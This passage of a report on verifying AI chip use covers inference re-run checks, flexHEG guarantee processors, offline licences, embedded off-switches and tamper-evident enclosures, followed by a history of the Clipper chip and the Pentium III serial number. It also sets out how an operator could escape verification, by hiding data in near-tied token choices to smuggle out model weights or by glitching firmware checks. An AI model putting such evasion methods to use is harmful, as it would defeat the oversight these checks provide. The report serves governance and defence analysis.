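Karvonen and colleagues accept that the numbers may differ slightly and measure by how much. Their method relies on how chatbots pick tokens. The model gives every possible next token a score, the software adds random noise to each score, and the chatbot picks the token with the highest total. A number called a seed determines the noise, so an inspector who knows the seed can reproduce the noise in the second run. An honest operator's totals will then differ from the inspector's only because of rounding.

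The inspector feeds the recorded prompt and answer through the model together, which is faster than generating the answer again. At each position, the inspector measures the gap between the recorded token's total and the highest total. The gap is zero if the recorded token has the highest total. A small gap suggests rounding, and a large one suggests that the operator did something else.

More than 98% of tokens matched exactly in honest runs. Karvonen and colleagues then made undeclared changes and counted how many tokens they needed to tell the altered model from the declared one.

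| Undeclared change | Two 8-billion-parameter models | 30-billion-parameter model, mixed GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Weights reduced to 4 bits | 100 to 500 tokens | A few thousand tokens |
| Wrong seed | 100 to 500 tokens | A few thousand tokens |
| KV cache reduced to 8 bits | 1,000 to 5,000 tokens | Detected reliably |
| Slightly more randomness (temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0) | At most a few thousand tokens | Not detected reliably |

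The larger model was harder to check because its honest runs came from different kinds of GPU and so varied more. When the inspector used the same hardware and software as the operator, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even the smallest changes. Combining the scores differently also restored good results on mixed GPUs.

Someone has to decide which differences to accept as honest. On the larger model, one widely used software package produced differences about as big as those from reducing the KV cache to 8 bits, so Karvonen and colleagues left it out of their main comparison. If an inspector accepted that package, an operator could reduce the KV cache to 8 bits without producing unusually large differences.

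These results complicate the sampling calculation. A record of 100 tokens may be too short to reveal even 4-bit weights, so the inspector would have to examine longer stretches or combine many records. An operator who made a small change in only a few scattered answers might escape detection, though a completely different model should be much easier to spot. False alarms are also a problem, because the 1% false-alarm rate at which Karvonen and colleagues judged their tests would give about 32 false alarms in 3,200 checks of honest records.

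An operator could supply more evidence by saving a compressed sample of the model's internal values with each answer. Karvonen and colleagues used such samples to detect 4-bit weights from two tokens. But an operator could write any text, run the declared model over it and save values that matched perfectly. The sample shows that the model processed the text, but the inspector still needs the seed to check that the model generated it.

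All of this requires access to the weights, the seeds and the operator's method of picking tokens. Karvonen and colleagues haven't tested speculative decoding, a common shortcut in which a small model drafts text for a larger one to check.

### Messages hidden in the tolerance

An operator could use the inspector's tolerance for rounding differences to smuggle data out. Whenever two tokens are nearly tied, the operator can choose either one, and the inspector will attribute the choice to rounding. A series of these choices can encode a message.

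Cankaya and colleagues estimate from related research that an operator could hide about 0.1 bits in each token. If 200,000 GPUs each produced 2,000 tokens a second, the operator could hide 40 million bits a second, enough to send out a 1 TB model in less than three days. This assumes that the GPUs are always busy and that the operator controls every answer. They estimate that faking hardware failures at a plausible rate would send out only about a thousand bits a day.

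The same estimate is much more favourable to an inspector for a small group of chips. At 0.1 bits per token, 128 chips could hide about 3 KB a second, so sending the 35 GB for one DiLoCo exchange would take about four months. Re-running enough of the work that produced a capped group's outgoing text could therefore block the kind of training that the cap alone allows.

The operator could reduce the tolerance by making its computations exactly repeatable. This is possible if the hardware, software and batch stay the same, and software can also make the results independent of the batch. Cankaya and colleagues point to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which released such software in 2026 and reported little loss of speed. The operator would then log its software versions, seeds and how it grouped requests, and the inspector could demand an exact match on identical hardware. This would be easiest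 in a data centre with one type of GPU and one set of software. Karvonen and colleagues expect many services to keep using a mixture of GPUs and software, so inspectors would still have to allow some tolerance for them.

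## Sealed chips with a built-in compliance processor

A second, much smaller processor beside each AI chip could read the instructions and data that go into the chip and stop it if the work broke a rule. It could detect training that stays inside a data centre, which a recorder at the edge misses, and could give more direct evidence of what a GPU is doing than a current sensor does. The most detailed design for such a processor is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG.

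The idea came from the researcher David "davidad" Dalrymple. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) described an early version. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) then commissioned a three-part report, published in April 2025. Dalrymple and a co-author, Nora Ammann, had listed ARIA as their affiliation in 2024, so the agency already had a stake in the idea.

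### Inside the enclosure

In the full design, the AI chip, its memory and a guarantee processor share a sealed enclosure. Data and instructions reach the chip only through the guarantee processor, which can also inspect parts of the chip's internal state. The guarantee processor encrypts whatever leaves the enclosure and signs statements about the chip's work. If someone breaks into the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the secret keys and can also permanently disable the chip by blowing thousands of tiny fuses. This circuit has no link to the guarantee processor, so nobody can trigger it remotely.

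Putting the memory inside the enclosure greatly reduces the amount of data that has to be encrypted. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate that encrypting everything an H100 exchanges with its HBM would take about 11% of the chip's computing power, compared with about 3% for its NVLink traffic.

The owner of a sealed chip could use it to prove, for example, that training a model took fewer than 10²⁵ operations, without revealing the exact number. Nvidia's existing attestations can't do this. The guarantee processor could also enforce rules, such as by halting a training run when it reaches a set limit or stopping a large model's weights from going to any chip without an enclosure.

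In *flexHEG*, a talk on the design, Davidad presents it as a way to secure hardware without enabling covert surveillance. In his original version, the chip would enforce the rules by itself and report nothing, and no authority would need to know who owned it or where it was. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* drops that goal for early versions. One reason is that a processor can't detect intent. A model searching a program for security flaws does the same computation whether its user wants to repair or exploit them. Another is that nobody could justify fully trusting an untested enclosure, so inspectors would still have to visit, and they would need a register of owners and locations.

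### Counting operations across many chips

A limit on training has to cover all the chips that worked on a model. Petrie and Aarne propose counting their operations like this:

1. The operator switches every chip off and on again to clear its memory. Each guarantee processor sets its count to zero.
2. While a chip works, its guarantee processor counts the operations.
3. When the chip sends data to another chip, the guarantee processor attaches a list of every chip that contributed to the data, with a count for each.
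4. The receiving processor merges this list with its own. If a chip appears on both lists, it keeps the higher count.
5. The total for the finished model is the sum of the counts on the final list.

The list prevents double counting. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each message carried only a running total, B would report 3,000, and A would add that to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With a list, A's entry stays at 2,000 and B's at 1,000, which gives the correct total of 3,000. A list for a million chips would take about 30 MB, which is small compared with the gigabytes that such chips normally exchange.

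A developer might try to restart the count by saving a half-trained model and reloading it as "training data". To prevent this, the guarantee processor could reject large amounts of outside data unless an auditor had vouched for the data or recorded its hash months earlier. Petrie and Aarne calculate that, with a limit of 10²⁶ operations and a delay of three months, a developer would need at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷ by restarting.

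The method depends on an accurate count from each chip, which is harder to get. Petrie and Aarne suggest using the chip's performance counters, the programs sent to it, or its power use. But the chip's own firmware controls the counters, and Kimpson and colleagues showed how much work a power meter can miss. The guarantee processor could check the chip more reliably by repeating a random sample of its calculations. Petrie and Aarne would like the processor to be about as fast as one of the many compute units on a Blackwell GPU so that it can do this. They consider automatic checking of a complete record of operations the most valuable advance, but say it needs significant research.

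Even a perfect count could miss a system made of several models. A developer could train each one separately, keep each below the limit, and send every question to the model best suited to it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* says such a system would probably perform worse than a single large model, and suggests that regulators look for many similar training runs happening at the same time.

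### New firmware, an added module or a new chip

Software could record a chip's work using existing confidential computing, but the owner could run different software. Enforcing a rule therefore requires changing the firmware or the hardware.

| Route | What changes | Time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | Processors already on the chip or its board get new code | 2 to 4 years if integration is easy | Relies on the chip's existing security, and outsiders can't easily audit it |
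| Added module | A new or replacement part, such as a network card | 2 to 4 years if integration is easy | An attacker can separate it from the chip more easily |
| Redesigned chip | The guarantee processor becomes part of the chip or its board | 3.7 to 7.9 years | Needs the chip maker's help and can't protect chips already made |

Redesigning the chip gives the strongest protection because signals that stay inside a chip are very hard to alter. Petrie and Aarne estimate that changing all the leading designs would take one to four years. Using Epoch AI's data, they estimate that older chips would stay useful for training the largest models for another 2.7 to 3.9 years.

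Petrie and Aarne think the network card is the best starting point for outside engineers. It already carries the traffic between servers, it can read HBM directly, and Amazon makes its own cards that act as a security barrier. But it doesn't carry the NVLink traffic between GPUs in the same rack, so a rule about that traffic would need another monitor or an enclosure around the whole rack. Enclosing a rack is simpler than enclosing each chip, but an attacker who got through would reach every GPU inside, and repairs would require opening the seal.

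The guarantee processor could also be built into the HBM. Memory makers are developing stacks that can do some computing themselves, and a processor there would have direct access to the weights. It could take snapshots of them and recheck some of the GPU's calculations. The same design might work with several companies' accelerators, since all the leading ones use HBM.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that an independent development programme would cost $10 million to $100 million. Their estimates for its separate projects total about 50 to 90 person-years, not including the work of combining the parts. They roughly estimate that data centres might accept a 1 to 2% increase in costs, or 5% if regulations required the system. They wanted it ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the big data centres planned for this decade. They estimated that a full programme started when they published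 in April 2025 would lead to deployment between 2027 and 2029.

### Licences that run out

A much simpler device could limit how long a chip works, without examining what the chip does. A regulator can't reliably switch off a smuggled chip remotely, because the owner can disconnect the chip. With offline licensing, the chip stops working unless it receives permission to continue.

O'Gara and colleagues describe a licence as a cryptographic key that works like a temporary password. It unlocks a set amount of work, such as a number of operations or memory transfers. After that, the chip shuts down or slows until the owner gets another licence. The owner can load the licence from a storage device, so the chip never has to be online. Ansari reports that in a version studied at RAND, an expired licence would cut a GPU to 1% of its normal performance. RAND's researchers compared this to Intel On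 Demand, a commercial service that unlocks features already built into a processor.

In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) argued that existing chips could support offline licensing within a year if they had three fairly common features. Firmware verification would stop the owner from replacing the code that checks licences. Rollback protection would stop the owner from reinstalling an older version without the check. Secure memory that keeps its contents when the power is off could record which licences the chip had used. Public documents suggest that the H100 has all three.

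An attacker might get past the firmware check with a voltage glitch, a brief disturbance of the power supply as the chip checks a signature. Petrie thought attacks on the scheme might need expensive equipment and would be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. The firmware would also have to be on the chip before sale, since a smuggler has no reason to install it.

Chip makers might want licensing because it could let them sell to customers whom export rules now exclude. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) recommended that the US Department of Commerce encourage licensing by publishing a list of security features. Exported chips with those features would be exempt from new restrictions.

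A licence for one chip doesn't limit the size of a training run, though. Suppose each licence allows 10²¹ operations, which would last a Rubin GPU about eight hours at its peak training rate. A developer with 10,000 licensed GPUs could use them together to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in those eight hours. The regulator would have to track who held the licences and how they had connected the chips.

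### Ten thousand locks on one chip

If one piece of firmware checks the licences, an attacker has to defeat only that. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across the chip instead. Each block controls some simple but essential function, such as addition or the routing of data, and needs its own licence:

1. When the chip starts, the block's usage allowance is zero, so its part of the chip doesn't work.
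2. The block generates a random number, and the owner passes it to the authority that issues licences.
3. The authority signs the number with its secret key and returns the signature as a licence.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key built permanently into its circuits. If the signature is valid, the block adds to its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops its part of the chip.

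An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the functions they control. Editing the circuits would take thousands of precise cuts per chip, and the features of a modern AI chip are smaller than most common editing tools can resolve. The blocks hold no secret that an attacker could steal, because they store only a public key, which can check licences but can't create them.

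The blocks would take up little of the chip. The signature-checking circuit needs about 9,000 logic gates of about four transistors each, so Petrie allows 40,000 transistors per block, which leaves a little extra for the rest. At that size, 10,000 blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari thinks this allowance is tight once designers add protection against voltage glitches and other attacks. But even if each block were three times as large, all 10,000 would use 1.5% of the transistors.

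Issuing the licences could be a bigger burden. If a million chips each had 10,000 blocks and every block needed two licences a day, the authority would have to sign about 230,000 licences a second. Every allowance also returns to zero when the power goes off, so a data centre couldn't restart after a power cut until new licences arrived.

Anyone who stole the authority's signing key could unlock every chip that accepts it, and if someone destroyed every copy, those chips would stop working permanently. Petrie suggests keeping backups in several countries, requiring several parties to use the key together, and giving different batches of chips different keys.

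The blocks would measure how much a chip was used, but not whether it was training a model or running one. A guarantee processor could tell the two apart if its methods worked, but the whole scheme would then depend on one processor and its enclosure. Ansari says nobody has published an estimate of how much a guarantee processor would slow the chip by handling all its traffic. Ansari favours adapting chips' existing counters for domestic rules and cooperative companies, and using a sealed guarantee processor for international agreements.

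### How close any of this is to use

Ansari rated the readiness of all 20 hardware mechanisms, taking the more cautious view where sources disagreed. Some mechanisms fell into more than one category, depending on the version.

| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | Working prototypes or products exist | Cloud billing records, power meters, site inspections, export controls |
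| Near term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Location checks by software, chip registers |
| Requires research and development | Plausible, but without a working prototype | On-chip metering, proof of training, guarantee processors, embedded off-switches |
| Speculative | No clear way to build it | Joint cryptographic approval of training runs |

The mechanisms a treaty would need most are mainly in the bottom two rows. The development and deployment times that Ansari cites for on-chip metering add up to five and a half to eight years. If the leading chip companies had started in October 2026, they would finish between 2032 and 2034. That is close to the top of Petrie and Aarne's range for a redesigned chip. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) want licences and built-in limits on operations to be part of a global "pause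 button" for AI training. They fear that AI could become dangerous as early as 2027 or 2028, but acknowledge that the hardware isn't ready.

Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that takes detailed power measurements, which a guarantee processor could use as one of its inputs. The US Department of Defense's *Secure Edge* (2025) describes GUARD, a project to build a prototype secure GPU for military and commercial devices. Its aims include protecting programs from outside interference and preventing data leaks. A device used for an AI treaty would need similar protection, but it would also have to resist the chip's user, whom GUARD is meant to defend.

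### Tamper-proof or tamper-evident

Manufacturers already make strong enclosures for smaller devices. IBM and Private Machines sell four devices with the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US standard for cryptographic equipment. Petrie and Aarne know of no public break of these four, although researchers broke an older IBM model. They still think a government could probably defeat the best enclosures available today. An AI chip is harder to enclose because it can give off 1,200 watts of heat, which has to escape through the enclosure wall.

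The wall could contain a fine wire mesh whose electrical resistance changes if someone drills through it. Other sensors could detect lasers, radiation or sudden changes in temperature, and a battery could keep them running when the power is off. If the sensors detected an attack, a circuit could destroy the chip with a surge of voltage. Petrie and Aarne also mention putting nanothermite, which burns very hot, on the chip's surface. A false alarm would ruin a working chip, so the sensors would have to be very reliable.

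A tamper-evident enclosure relies on seals, cameras and visits from inspectors, as nuclear monitoring does, and needs no self-destruct mechanism. Petrie and Aarne think a small team could adapt existing methods to data centres and have them in use within one to three years. Attackers have reportedly broken some Cold War seals, but they would struggle to do this to a large share of a data centre's chips unnoticed.

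The kind of tamper protection a chip needs depends on what its owner promises. If a country only has to prove what its chips have done, seals that show tampering are enough, because inspectors can doubt the records from any chip whose seal is broken. But if the country promises that its chips will never train a model above some limit, inspectors who find broken seals will learn that it cheated only after it has unrestricted chips. For promises like this, Petrie and Aarne want the chip to disable itself before an attacker can remove the controls.

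Ansari argues that evidence of tampering is the right standard overall, and compares it to the International Atomic Energy Agency's approach. A company trying to avoid licence fees will mostly look for software flaws, which signed firmware can address. A well-funded criminal group might use voltage glitches. Governments have laboratories that can open and alter individual chips, but doing this to thousands would be impractical. The hardware therefore has to make cheating more expensive than following the rules for companies and criminals, and leave traces if a government interferes.

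This is a good argument for a treaty that allows inspections, but a weaker one for export controls, because no inspector will see the seal on a smuggled chip.

### Trusting a chip from a rival's factory

Even a perfect enclosure would not help if someone had put a hidden function in the guarantee processor before sealing it. Ansari considers this the most serious threat from governments, because one change during design or manufacturing could affect every chip in a production run. China might suspect that the US had added a way to spy on Chinese data centres, while the US might suspect that chips made in China would report false totals.

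The guarantee processor in the flexHEG design is meant to be small and simple enough for outsiders to check. Its designers would publish the circuits and firmware, and inspectors would take random chips apart and compare them with the published plans. This destroys the chips, but the sample can be fairly small. If 1% of the guarantee processors had altered circuits, examining 300 would find at least one about 95% of the time. The comparison would not reveal a hidden function in the published design itself, so inspectors would have to recognise it in the plans.

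Petrie and Aarne suggest two further precautions. Engineers could use programmable chips, whose regular structure makes physical changes easier to spot. They could also put three guarantee processors from different manufacturers in each enclosure and require two to agree, so that a single compromised processor couldn't approve forbidden work. Petrie and Aarne warn, though, that using more suppliers may give saboteurs more opportunities to interfere with the chip. The AI chip's design could stay secret, since the guarantee processor would monitor its inputs and outputs from outside.

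*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods for checking chips from design through manufacture and finds that none gives enough protection by itself. It recommends combining several methods and applying the strictest checks to the most important chips. It also proposes having neutral organisations carry out the checks, and suggests ways for manufacturers to share evidence without revealing trade secrets. Factories would have to cooperate, and the industry is secretive. Cankaya's gateway avoids part of this problem because each side supplies and trusts its own processor, whereas a guarantee processor sealed in with the chip has to satisfy both sides.

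### Who controls the rules

Whoever can change a guarantee processor's rules, or refuse to renew its licence, controls the chip. Ansari points out that this power would be concentrated in the few countries that produce advanced chips, mainly the United States, and expects many other countries to reject it. The International Atomic Energy Agency, by comparison, works with its members' consent and can't switch off their reactors.

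*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* acknowledges that a global system of control could lead to serious abuse. Its main answer is to share control by requiring several states to sign each change. Petrie and Aarne include a short program that counts the valid signatures on an update and accepts the update only if there are enough.

Requiring more signatures makes it harder to add a rule, but easier to stop the chips by blocking licence renewals. Suppose five states share control and every update needs four signatures. Three states can't impose a rule on the other two, but any two can block a change, including an urgent security repair. If licence renewals also need four signatures, any two states could shut down every chip by refusing to sign. In general, if *n* states share control and *k* must sign, *n* − *k* + 1 of them can block a decision. A licence could instead need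 only one state's signature, but each state could then keep its own chips running even if the others objected.

One safeguard would be a basic set of uses that no one could take away, such as running small groups of chips or approved models. An expired licence would then restrict a chip without making it useless. But nobody could force owners to install changes to the rules defining these uses, so a loophole might stay open for as long as the chips lasted.

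States could also use the guarantee processor only to prove claims, without giving it the power to stop a chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* argues that this would give governments no new means of coercion. An intermediate version would let an owner lock in a rule for a fixed period and prove to others that it was in force. Two countries might each accept a limit for two years and agree to renew it six months before it expired. If one didn't renew, the other would have six months' warning.

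None of these arrangements could permanently bind a country that can make its own AI chips, because it could start producing chips without guarantee processors. Leaving would be much harder for a country that imports all its chips.

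## The Clipper chip and the Pentium III serial number, 1993 to 2000

In 1993 the US government asked telephone makers to install a sealed encryption chip called Clipper, and two government agencies would hold its keys. In 1999 Intel gave each Pentium III processor a serial number that software could read. The government had money to buy Clipper phones, and Intel made about 85% of the world's computer processors, but both features failed within a few years. They led to arguments about secret designs and features that owners hadn't asked for, and the arguments about AI chips today are much the same.

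### A telephone that police couldn't tap

In 1992 AT&T announced the TSD-3600D, a small box that plugged in between the base and handset of an ordinary telephone. It encrypted calls to anyone with a similar box, using a public cipher called the Data Encryption Standard (DES). Matt Blaze, who was then starting his career as a security researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that the government worried criminals would use the boxes to defeat wiretaps.

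The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had an alternative, the Clipper chip, which encrypted calls more strongly than DES but let police decrypt them. In February 1993 the FBI's director, William Sessions (1993), sent the White House a secret briefing on how to get the chip into AT&T's product. AT&T would have 10,000 DES boxes ready by April. The FBI proposed buying 9,000 boxes with Clipper inside for about $1,000 each, using money from the Justice Department's asset forfeiture fund. The boxes would cost about half as much as the secure phones the FBI already bought, so they would be useful to the government even if nobody else wanted one.

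The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) announced Clipper on 16 April as a voluntary programme. A presidential directive, summarised in the White House's *Public Encryption Management*, told the Attorney General to buy Clipper devices and ask manufacturers to install the chip. It also told the Commerce Department to write a standard that federal agencies could use when buying such equipment. In *AT&T Press Release on Clipper*, circulated by Banisar (1993), AT&T said the same day that it would put Clipper in all its secure phones except those for classified government work. AT&T also recalled the phone model that used DES.

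The government could also use export law, which treated encryption products as munitions and required a licence to sell them abroad. In February 1994 the White House announced new procedures that would allow companies to export products with the chip to most countries. Officials hoped these products would reduce demand for encryption that police couldn't read, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996).

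### How police would decrypt a call

Clipper relied on key escrow, which means leaving a copy of a key with a third party who may release it only under agreed conditions. It worked like this:

1. A company called Mykotronx programmed each chip with a serial number and its own secret 80-bit key, the unit key. The owner couldn't read or change either.
2. The unit key had two parts, and each went to a different government agency. A government text that Godwin (1994) circulated named them as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is part of the Commerce Department, and the Treasury's Automated Systems Division. One part was useless without the other.
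3. At the start of a call, the two phones agreed on a new session key. The chips used it to encrypt the conversation with a secret cipher called Skipjack.
4. Each chip also sent a law enforcement access field. This contained the chip's serial number and a copy of the session key, which the chip had encrypted with its unit key. The chip then encrypted the whole field with a family key, which was the same in every Clipper chip.
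5. Police who were tapping the line opened the field with the family key and read the serial number.
6. They presented the serial number and a court order to both agencies, combined the two parts of the unit key, and used it to recover the session key and decrypt the call.

Both phones in a call used the same session key, so police needed only one phone's unit key to hear both sides. But that unit key would also decrypt every other call the phone made, including those before or after the period the court had authorised. NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) records that an industry organisation raised this problem and said a different design could prevent it. NIST replied that it would rely on administrative rules for how the keys were handled, and that later chips could have technical controls.

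Skipjack's 80-bit keys allowed about 16 million times as many possibilities as the 56-bit keys of DES. The government invited several outside experts with security clearances to examine the cipher, and they found no shortcut for breaking it, although they had limited time and resources. Others could not check this finding because the cipher was secret. NIST argued that it had to stay secret because otherwise companies could make devices that used Skipjack without the access field. The chip was built to resist attempts to extract the design. NIST gave estimates that specialised laboratories would need one to four years and $1 million to $4 million to do so.

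### Objections and Blaze's discovery

NIST received 298 comments on the proposed standard from industry organisations and individuals, and nearly all opposed it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, collected and forwarded 225 of them, so the total partly reflects its campaign. The most common complaints included the cipher's secrecy (208 comments) and the lack of any guarantee that the government wouldn't later ban other encryption (205).

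Another 21 commenters doubted that criminals would use a phone that the government had announced it could tap. This was a serious problem for a voluntary scheme, and it made a later ban seem more likely. NIST answered that the administration would not propose laws to limit encryption. However, the Electronic Privacy Information Center obtained FBI records, described in its *Efforts to Ban Encryption in the 1990s*, which show that the Bureau thought this kind of encryption had to be compulsory. It was therefore reasonable to suspect a later ban, even though the White House never adopted the FBI's position.

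The NSA then gave Blaze samples of a newer encryption card with the same access system as Clipper, and agreed to let him publish what he found. In 1994 he showed that a user could get the full protection of Skipjack, and communicate with ordinary Clipper devices, while making the access field useless to police. The *New York Times* put the story at the top of its front page.

NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*, released on 2 June 1994, pointed out that the flaw didn't expose anyone's calls to eavesdroppers. It quoted Blaze's estimate of a 28-minute delay, far too long for setting up a phone call. NIST added that the designers had known a user could defeat the access feature with enough time and trouble, and that anyone who wanted to avoid a wiretap would more likely use a different device or encrypt the call a second time.

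NIST was right about the delay, but its reply damaged the case for Clipper by conceding that people could easily avoid the feature that police wanted. Blaze's result also weakened the main argument for keeping Skipjack secret, which was that secrecy would stop people from using the cipher without giving the government access. He got this result in about a year, with an ordinary computer and a sample card, while the outside panel studied the cipher.

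### A product with one large customer

AT&T was the only company that made a full product around the escrow system. By early 1996 it had sold between 10,000 and 15,000 of its encryption boxes, according to the National Research Council, and some didn't contain a Clipper chip. AT&T had dropped its plan to use Clipper in every model. Two of the four models used only AT&T's own ciphers, and a third offered a choice between those and Clipper. The fourth used only Clipper and sold mainly to US government customers.

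NIST had estimated that the agencies holding the keys would spend $14 million to set up the system and $16 million a year to run it. At that rate, running the system would have cost over $1,000 a year for every box AT&T had sold, about the price of the box. Most of the government's boxes stayed unopened in storage for more than ten years, according to the photograph page *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*.

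Blaze thinks key escrow would have failed even without the flaw he found. A growing database of everyone's keys would have been a very attractive target for spies and thieves. Clipper also required people to buy special hardware when ordinary computers could increasingly do strong encryption in software at almost no extra cost.

The government tried several revised schemes under the name "key recovery", then gave up by the end of the decade and relaxed the export rules. The NSA published Skipjack in 1998. In 2015, NIST withdrew its *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994) as obsolete.

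Encryption was still a small problem for wiretaps in 2010, despite the FBI's earlier worries. Blaze cites official figures showing that police encountered it in six of 3,194 wiretaps that year, and that it never stopped them from getting the evidence. The figures predate the widespread use of encrypted messaging apps, so they don't show how large the problem is now.

### The number in the Pentium III

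Intel announced the processor serial number in January 1999, shortly before the Pentium III went on sale. Intel programmed a different 96-bit number into each chip at the factory, and any program running on the PC could read it with a standard instruction. Intel described the number as an identifier for the processor "and, by association, its system" (quoted in Shimpi, *Intel Pentium III*, 1999).

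Intel gave several commercial reasons for the number. Companies could use it to track their PCs. In answers for PC makers, published by The Register (2000), Intel said that online services could also check it alongside a user's name and password for extra confidence. According to MC Press Online's *Out of Blue*, Intel vice president Patrick Gelsinger expected websites and protected chat rooms to identify visitors by it, and said that over 30 companies had committed to using it. The number could also help police trace stolen chips and help software companies limit piracy.

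Intel wanted to add the Pentium III serial number, a random number generator and other features to PCs in 1999 as a base for more security features in later years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Latest News from AMD and Intel*.

The serial number would have provided little security. Schneier (1999), in *Intel's Processor ID*, compared it to a national identity card. A shopkeeper can examine a card for signs of forgery, but a website could only request a PC's number and accept the reply, which a fraudster could falsify by changing the software. The signed attestations of current Nvidia GPUs avoid this weakness.

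The number worked better for tracking people who weren't trying to deceive anyone. Suppose someone bought books from one website under their own name and read about an illness on another anonymously. If both sites recorded the serial number, they could compare records and work out who the reader was. Barry Steinhardt of the American Civil Liberties Union called the number "the computer equivalent of Social Security numbers" in the ACLU's *Privacy Downside to Intel Inside*.

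### The boycott and Intel's retreat

Three privacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Junkbusters and Privacy International, called for a boycott of Intel products and changed the company's "Intel Inside" logo to "Big Brother Inside". Jason Catlett, the president of Junkbusters, wanted Intel to destroy the Pentium III chips it had already made. Steve May, an Arizona state representative, planned a bill to ban the chip's sale in the state, according to The Newtown Bee. The Dutch magazine Computable reported that another group, the Center for Democracy and Technology, was complaining to the US Federal Trade Commission as PC makers were about to launch machines with the chip.

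At first, users could turn the serial number off, but it came back on whenever the PC restarted, according to the press report *Privacy groups to announce boycott of Intel products*. Intel then supplied a program that kept the number off unless the user turned it on. Nextgov's *Intel* (2000) reported that the company eventually agreed to work with PC makers to switch the number off before their machines shipped.

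Intel conceded less in public. In its answers for PC makers, it called the boycott's organisers "three of the more extreme privacy organizations" and said that press coverage had lessened. But leaving the number off by default made it much less useful to the companies that were supposed to build services around it. An online shop can't rely on a number that most of its customers' PCs don't supply, and few customers would look for a setting that made them easier to track.

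In spring 2000 Intel confirmed that Willamette, the chip that became the Pentium 4, would have no serial number. McCullagh (2000), in *Intel nixes ID tracking numbers in future 1.5 GHz Willamette chip*, cited an Intel source and reported that the company wanted to avoid another privacy campaign. A week later, Intel's British office denied that privacy was a reason. The Register (2000) didn't believe the denial and attributed the decision to both worried customers and a lack of interest from software companies. Both explanations are plausible, because the privacy campaign had led Intel to turn the number off, which gave software companies much less reason to use it.

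### Who wanted the features and who could avoid them

Clipper's access field helped the police but not the phone's owner. Owners were expected to accept it in return for stronger encryption, and government purchases were meant to persuade manufacturers. Intel's number could benefit more people, including the IT departments that bought large numbers of PCs. But home users, the ones who would be tracked across the web, had little to gain from it. The Newtown Bee notes that Sun Microsystems already put serial numbers in its UltraSparc chips without a comparable protest. Sun sold mainly to businesses and laboratories, which may explain much of the difference.

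Outsiders could examine Intel's feature much more easily than Clipper. Intel documented the instruction for reading the serial number, so any programmer could try it. Skipjack and the method for creating the access field were classified, and Blaze could test the system only because the NSA gave him a card. But Intel's documentation didn't rule out undocumented features in its chips. In March 1999 The Register's *Unique serial number exists in all 25 micron Intel chips* quoted an anonymous Intel designer who claimed that the earlier Pentium II, Celeron and Xeon chips already contained serial numbers. Most buyers had no practical way to check this.

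Buyers of encryption could choose one of AT&T's models without Clipper, or use PGP, a free encryption program that had spread around the world. The law didn't require anyone to buy a Clipper phone, and the Congressional Research Service advised in 1994 that the government would need new legislation to impose the chip outside federal agencies. Buyers of a new PC had fewer choices, because most machines had Intel processors. This may be why the Pentium III led to a boycott and a proposed state ban, while most people could ignore Clipper phones.

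### The fear of losing foreign customers

Clipper gave foreign buyers a reason to avoid it. A German bank that encrypted its calls with the chip would have been protected from most eavesdroppers, but two US agencies would have held the keys. The bank also could not have checked NIST's assurance that Skipjack contained no hidden weakness. In comments to NIST, 36 organisations and individuals warned that the standard would make American hardware and software companies less competitive abroad. *It Came From Planet Clipper* argues more generally that products with built-in wiretap access would lose sales wherever local companies offered similar products without it.

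NIST replied that Clipper was voluntary and that manufacturers could still make other encryption products. This was true in the United States, but the export rules made it hard to sell strong encryption abroad unless it had the access feature. Companies often sold the weaker, exportable version in both markets to avoid the cost of making two. Stephen Walker (1994), who had worked at the NSA before founding a computer security company, told a Senate subcommittee that the export rules were harming the US economy.

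The government may have abandoned key escrow mainly because the industry warned of lost sales, as Jarvis and Martin argue in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*. They approached 55 people from government, industry, universities and campaign groups, and about a dozen agreed to be interviewed. The sample is small, and Jarvis and Martin acknowledge that former officials may still be bound by secrecy or want to defend their records. Earlier researchers gave more weight to Congress, where members had proposed bills to loosen the encryption rules. The two explanations overlap, because members had heard the same warnings from companies, and one of the bills was called the Promotion of Commerce On-Line in the Digital Era Act.

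European objections to the Pentium III were mainly about privacy. The European Union's data protection directive, in effect since October 1998, restricted what companies could do with personal data. In November 1999 an advisory panel of the European Parliament asked members to consider legal measures to keep the chips out of Europeans' computers. By then Intel had arranged for the serial number to be off by default, and it's unclear whether the company lost any foreign sales. But Intel sold the same processor almost everywhere, so a ban in one large market would have been expensive.

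Foreign buyers of Clipper had to worry about a backdoor that the US government had announced, and buyers of the Pentium III worried about who might use a serial number that Intel had announced. In 2025, Chinese officials questioned Nvidia about a possible hidden feature in its H20 chip. That concern is harder for a company to answer because it has to show that the feature doesn't exist.

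## Computer export limits and the copy-protection bill, 1990 to 2006

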